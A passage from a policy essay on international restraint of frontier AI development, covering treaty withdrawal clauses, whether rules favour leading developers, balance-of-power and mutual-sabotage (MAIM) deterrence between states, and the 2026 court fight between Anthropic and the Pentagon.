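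| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Developers in member countries | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | Development pauses | Free of the treaty's limits |
| US–Chinese pause | Two governments | A breach of the pause | The other side restarts | Free, unless both refuse to sell chips |
| Finnish and Norwegian Call | Nobody yet | A model crosses a capability threshold | None; governments meet | No change |
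| Scientists' letter | Developers of models capable of cyberattacks | A containment failure | Publication | Not settled |
| Amodei's plan | American developers | Capabilities outrun safeguards | Blocked training or release | China loses chips and remote access |

### How members could leave

A government that fears being trapped may refuse to sign, so most treaties let members leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares the exit rules of earlier weapons and environmental agreements. He finds that none of the agreements defined a goal that would end it once achieved. Their exit rules mostly cover withdrawal by dissatisfied members.

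| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, with the earliest exit at the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States gave notice in 2001 and left in 2002 |
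| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after three years in force | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice again in 2025 |

Members may be able to leave a treaty even if it has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they generally can't withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving too. Finke thinks a likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

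He recommends a five-year agreement to cap training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

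The notice period is based on how fast a rival could build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building. The quickest frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Four months' notice is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, and it may have to be shorter still if construction speeds up.

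However, the same clause would help a member that wanted to race. It could buy chips, secure electricity and plan its training run without breaking the cap, and then give notice. If it secretly started training that day, it would need to hide the run for only four months. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a breach, as in the earlier example, would be too slow. The agreement should therefore allow much more frequent inspections as soon as any member gives notice, and release the other members on the same day as the one that leaves.

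A fixed end date can also weaken restraint while the agreement lasts. If each side would gain by cheating and both know that they will race after year five, neither can punish a breach in the final quarter. Both then expect cheating in that quarter, which removes the reward for restraint in the quarter before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. The problem disappears if each side prefers to comply as long as the other does. If each would gain by cheating, a possible extension helps by making the end date uncertain. Having the agreement continue unless members vote to end it would help more, but governments might then be less willing to sign.

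Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. A working chip agreement might therefore allow a stricter treaty by removing the strongest reason for letting members leave.

### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Many critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that keep others out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams end up writing the rules meant for them, and objected that Amodei had not explained who would control the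 regulator.

Belfield answers the worry about cost by arguing that a high threshold spares small companies entirely and that compliance would be a small part of the cost of a frontier training run. This is convincing for audits and paperwork, but it doesn't answer the worry about chips, because a government that decides who may own enough of them also decides who may compete at the frontier.

A cap on training compute could protect the leading companies even if it applied equally to everyone. Suppose three companies have already trained models with 3 × 10²⁷ operations when governments set the limit at 10²⁷. Newcomers could not match those models by the same method, and the three companies could keep selling them. Governments could avoid this by setting the cap no lower than the compute used to train the largest existing model, which would weaken it, or by also restricting how companies use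 models above the cap.

Rules on speed can work the other way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits at the safety threshold while its rival catches up. Amodei's waiting period would also burden the leaders most, because it would apply mainly to companies that release much stronger models. Anthropic has so far imposed only a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety research. A company might choose such a short wait because it fears being overtaken or because it wants to look responsible.

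Countries have a similar complaint. A chip agreement would let the countries that already have frontier developers decide which others may have them, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers. Belfield's agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. That offer would need to be substantial, because governments that feel excluded could turn to WAICO instead.

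### Slow treaties and two missing governments

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks politicians have misread the problem and are losing control of the companies, not the technology. He expects a global agreement to take years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He told the news agency AWP that governments could already enforce EU law and the laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

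Treaties are slow, and the Council of Europe's convention still lacked enough ratifications in October. Governments can use existing law while they negotiate. It can punish the damage an agent does, but it can't set a common pace for companies in different countries.

Governments can also negotiate in stages. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed countries to research on the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would reverse the order for AI because capabilities grow so quickly, so governments would impose the cap first and agree later on when to relax it.

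The absence of the United States and China is a harder problem. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that, the day before the Call, senior American and Chinese leaders pledged further talks on AI safety, but this pledge commits neither country to a limit. Without the two countries, the Call's signatories could still set up a certification scheme and bar uncertified products from their own markets. That might change what American companies sell in Europe, but it probably wouldn't change what they train at home.

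Another problem with chip denial is that Washington already uses it against China for other reasons. A certificate would be worth little to Beijing if the United States blocked advanced chips whatever China did. Belfield would build his chip agreement on the existing export controls, so it could give China a reason to join only if Washington were prepared to lift them once China was certified. That would mean giving up part of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

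## Could a balance of power restrain developers instead?

The United States and China have not agreed on a common limit on AI, so for now any restraint on either comes from the other's strength. This is a balance of power, in which rivals can resist or punish one another but no common authority stands above them. In AI, the term can describe relations between governments, between developers, or between a developer and its own government, and each balance restrains something different.

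### Balancing between states

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He shares the realists' starting point and argues that when one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others can build up their own strength (internal balancing) or join forces (external balancing). States that do neither risk conquest, so Waltz expects balances to keep forming even if no government sets out to create one. He also thought two great powers were more stable than several, because each can watch the other closely and neither depends much on allies. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer adds that great powers usually stop seeking more power only when others stop them.

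The purpose of balancing is to prevent one state from dominating the others, not to prevent war. European coalitions fought for years to contain Louis XIV and Napoleon, and internal balancing is often an arms race. By that standard, an AI race between the United States and China would be a success if neither pulled decisively ahead, even if both developed AI too capable for safety research to cope with.

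Balancing also often fails to stop a state from becoming dominant. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another state would bear the burden of stopping Germany, which Mearsheimer calls buck-passing. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC because they could not hold a coalition together. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and finds no general tendency towards balance. The Soviet collapse also did not lead other states to form a coalition against the United States.

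The failure most relevant to AI is preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. In 1914, some German leaders preferred immediate war to war after Russia had finished rearming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI could create the same fear. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so two rivals may each believe they are ahead and expect to win a war.

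### Deterrence by sabotage

The most developed proposal for a balance between states is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overpower every other state. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that seemed close to superintelligence, and governments that know this would have little reason to try to build it alone.

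Sabotage would escalate in steps. A government would start by spying on the rival project, then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors check what the centres are doing.

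The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still retaliate after an attack. Tan uses a formula to show why that logic does not carry over to an AI race. Let V be the gain from a successful nuclear first strike, π its chance of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of launching it. Striking is as good as waiting when

V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

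If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.5, a strike has to be worth more than 102 to be attractive. If π, its chance of success, falls to 0.1, it has to be worth more than 910. Weapons that survive an attack make success unlikely and so protect both sides. In Tan's AI race, the loser has nothing comparable to retaliate with, so waiting provides no safety.

MAIM is meant to avoid this problem through sabotage before anyone wins. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation, and can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

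Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, see three main weaknesses. AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A government may not be able to tell how far a rival's AI has advanced. A threat to attack a nuclear power may not be credible, since American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

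Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about small steps by naming a red line, intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, since no state has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years. If Abecassis is right, governments would have to draw the line earlier, where the danger is harder to demonstrate. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage helps only if outsiders can both observe and interrupt some stage of progress, and treats this as the central condition.

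The credibility of a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project depends heavily on how likely the threatening government thinks the project is to lead to dominance. Suppose the government would lose 100 units if the rival became dominant. Sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this, but also a 5 per cent chance of starting a war in which the government would lose 500, an expected loss of 25. If p is the probability that the project would lead to dominance, the expected benefit of sabotage is 50p, which exceeds 25 only when p is above one half. Leaders who think superintelligence is unlikely would therefore not carry out the threat, and their rivals would know this.

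Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues also objected, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 10, rivals would stop nine attempts in ten, and sabotage leaves a state no worse off than giving up. Trying is then worth 1 on average before costs, so the threat deters only if the attempt is expensive or sabotage does further harm. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined state might race anyway, but argue that protecting the project would divert money from research, and that refusing all talks would reveal the state's intentions.

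Researchers disagree about whether states should protect their AI projects from attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states leave their projects open to attack, as the superpowers accepted vulnerability to each other's missiles. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, recommend more protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, would make the American AI industry more resilient so that an attack achieves little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience is safer if an attack is the main danger, but it also removes the pressure that would slow the race.

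The fear behind MAIM may be exaggerated. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is very unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another, because submarines can hide, defenders can use decoys, and an attacker cannot rehearse under real conditions. If he is right, a country that fell behind would be worse off but would survive, and sabotage would rarely be worth the risk. In the same volume, Karl Mueller in effect replies that what leaders believe matters more than what is true. He also notes that China might be content to let American companies develop the technology first and then copy them.

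Much like a treaty, the threat of sabotage would affect developers through their home government's law. Mueller points out that private firms may refuse to make costly changes to their data centres that are meant to preserve stability.

### Rivalry between developers

Competition restrains developers very well in some ways. If one doubles its prices or lets its product decline, customers can switch to another. As long as several companies are close to the frontier, none can dictate terms to the whole economy, much as a balance of power keeps any one state from dominating the others.

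A balance of power does much less about a danger that everyone shares. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $30 million and lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The test is worth $100 million to society. If the developer would bear only 5 per cent of the damage, the test is worth $5 million to the developer, which saves $25 million by skipping it. Pressure from customers does not correct this, because most of the victims would be other people. A monopolist would face the same incentive, although it could afford the test more easily and would have less to fear from a delay. In the RAND volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

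Waltz's two ways of balancing also work differently for companies than for states. Internal balancing, in which a developer improves its own models in response to a stronger rival, is the race itself. External balancing would require weaker developers to join forces against the leader, which competition law restricts. Companies also cannot lawfully sabotage each other. The remaining deterrent is the threat to race if others do, which can support a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only under certain conditions.

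### Developers and the state: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal calls for a "productive and predictable" balance between AI companies and the US government, and concludes that none exists. The companies have far more money to develop AI than the government does. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party is clearly in command.

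His example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had used the company's Claude models since 2024 and agreed in July 2025 to pay it up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

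In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 24 February 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He said that if the company did not agree within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The court observed that the designation treated Anthropic as a threat to national security, while using the Act would have treated it as essential.

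Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. By early March the Pentagon had designated the company under two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in California | Ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
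| April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal court in California | Set aside one designation and the wider ban |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law in her case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic was not one. The law in the Washington case applies to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read this to cover training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not because of Anthropic's public statements.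 Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

Under the Washington ruling, contractors still cannot use Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

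The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thinks the armed forces cannot rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. That would justify ending the contract, though it is a weaker justification for Hegseth's original order, which also covered contractors' non-military work with Anthropic.

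Neither side could make the other give way. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon's business, which it says cost it billions of dollars. But the loss did not cripple the company. It raised $81.3 billion in its public share sale on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. According to Lin's ruling, the government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Segal could fairly call this unpredictable, because the outcome depended on the wording of two statutes.

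The dispute is weak evidence that a balance between companies and the state makes AI safer. The two sides argued about how the Pentagon could use a model, not how fast Anthropic could develop the next one, and the government wanted fewer limits. Competition between developers also strengthened the government's position, because Hegseth could point to other suppliers. If every developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, he could not have made that threat, although such an agreement might have broken competition law.

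National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling may let the government use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer that promised a multilateral body to refuse certain military uses might then risk the same treatment from its own government.

### Does equality steady a rivalry?

A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that a state that is level with its rival has little reason to fear domination and so little reason to attack. The reader added that the size of the gap between countries matters more than how capable either one is.

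Some theorists doubt that equality is safe. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading power. In Gan's model, equality is also a disadvantage for a pause in AI development, because a secret advance by an equal rival leaves the other side less time to respond.

These results concern different dangers. Equality lowers the incentive to attack a rival openly, but it raises the reward for secretly cheating on an agreement. Which effect matters more depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two countries are three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 per cent more capable. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Equality is reassuring only while a small lead stays small, and AI that speeds up AI research could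 quickly make it large.

The present balance may also be less equal than it looks. Chinese models are some months behind American ones, but Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters and China about 15 per cent. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the United States could use its fivefold advantage to pull away. A government that expected to be left behind would be in something like Germany's position in 1914, close to its rival in strength but afraid of the future. It might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race, which Rendall and colleagues think more likely at first.

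### Balance and institution compared

| | Balance of power between states | Multilateral body |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | One state's dominance, but not a danger that all the rivals accept | Breaches of an agreed limit, including a limit on a shared danger |
| What it must observe | A rival's overall capability and how close it is to a decisive lead | Particular activities, such as training runs above a threshold |
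| Speed | A government can act within days once it is convinced | Inspectors report, members debate, and governments then enforce |
| Newcomers | Rivals ignore weak ones and threaten strong ones | Can offer membership, chips or market access in return for oversight |
| Typical failure | False alarm, buck-passing or preventive war | Shallow rules, slow decisions or a home-state veto |

A balance of power can act faster than a multilateral body. The Seabed Authority may wait two years for answers to its questions, while a government that discovered a dangerous project could begin disrupting it the same week. But a balance of power depends on information that is harder to get. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training have to establish whether a run passed a given number of operations, whereas intelligence officers relying on MAIM would have to judge how powerful a rival's unreleased model is and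 what it will soon make possible.

States too weak to sabotage anyone have almost no influence in a balance of power. If the United States and China both decided to race, a country such as Kenya, which signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call, could do nothing to deter them. It could at least vote in a multilateral body, although its vote might not change much.

### Why each may need the other

Rival governments are unlikely to halt development on trust. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they would want a way to detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage could provide one before a treaty exists. They call MAIM's tools the "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. Some treaty advocates also rely on force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international ban on frontier development whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

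Deterrence in turn needs the kind of information that inspectors collect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how governments without it could miss the advance that gives a rival dominance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with built-in controls could help states assure one another that AI development will not upset the overall balance of power. Even if the balance does shift, states might still be able to give a narrower assurance that their AI is not undermining another state's nuclear deterrent.

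The superpowers combined deterrence with agreed rules during the Cold War. Their 1972 arms agreements, SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, left each side able to destroy the other and relied on no court or international inspectorate. But both agreements barred the two governments from interfering with the satellites that each used to check on the other. These rules protected the information that made deterrence work. Washington and Beijing could make a similar agreement on AI, for example by promising not to hide large data centres from satellites, without first agreeing on a cap.

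Military strikes can also reduce the information that later strikes depend on. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the attack pushed Iraq into a secret weapons programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites. A country whose data centre had been bombed would likewise have a strong reason to hide the next one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to push states towards transparency, but these cases suggest that threatening an attack may work better than carrying one out.

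Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, propose an arrangement between a balance of power and a treaty. They doubt that governments can limit AI itself, because inspections could expose so much. The leading states and companies would instead form an "AI cartel" that keeps military systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets.

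The strongest parties would enforce these rules out of self-interest, so the cartel would have the powerful backers that the UN's bodies lack. But it would need government approval to avoid trouble with competition law, and its rules would cover only how armed forces use AI, so developers could go on training more powerful general-purpose models as fast as they liked.
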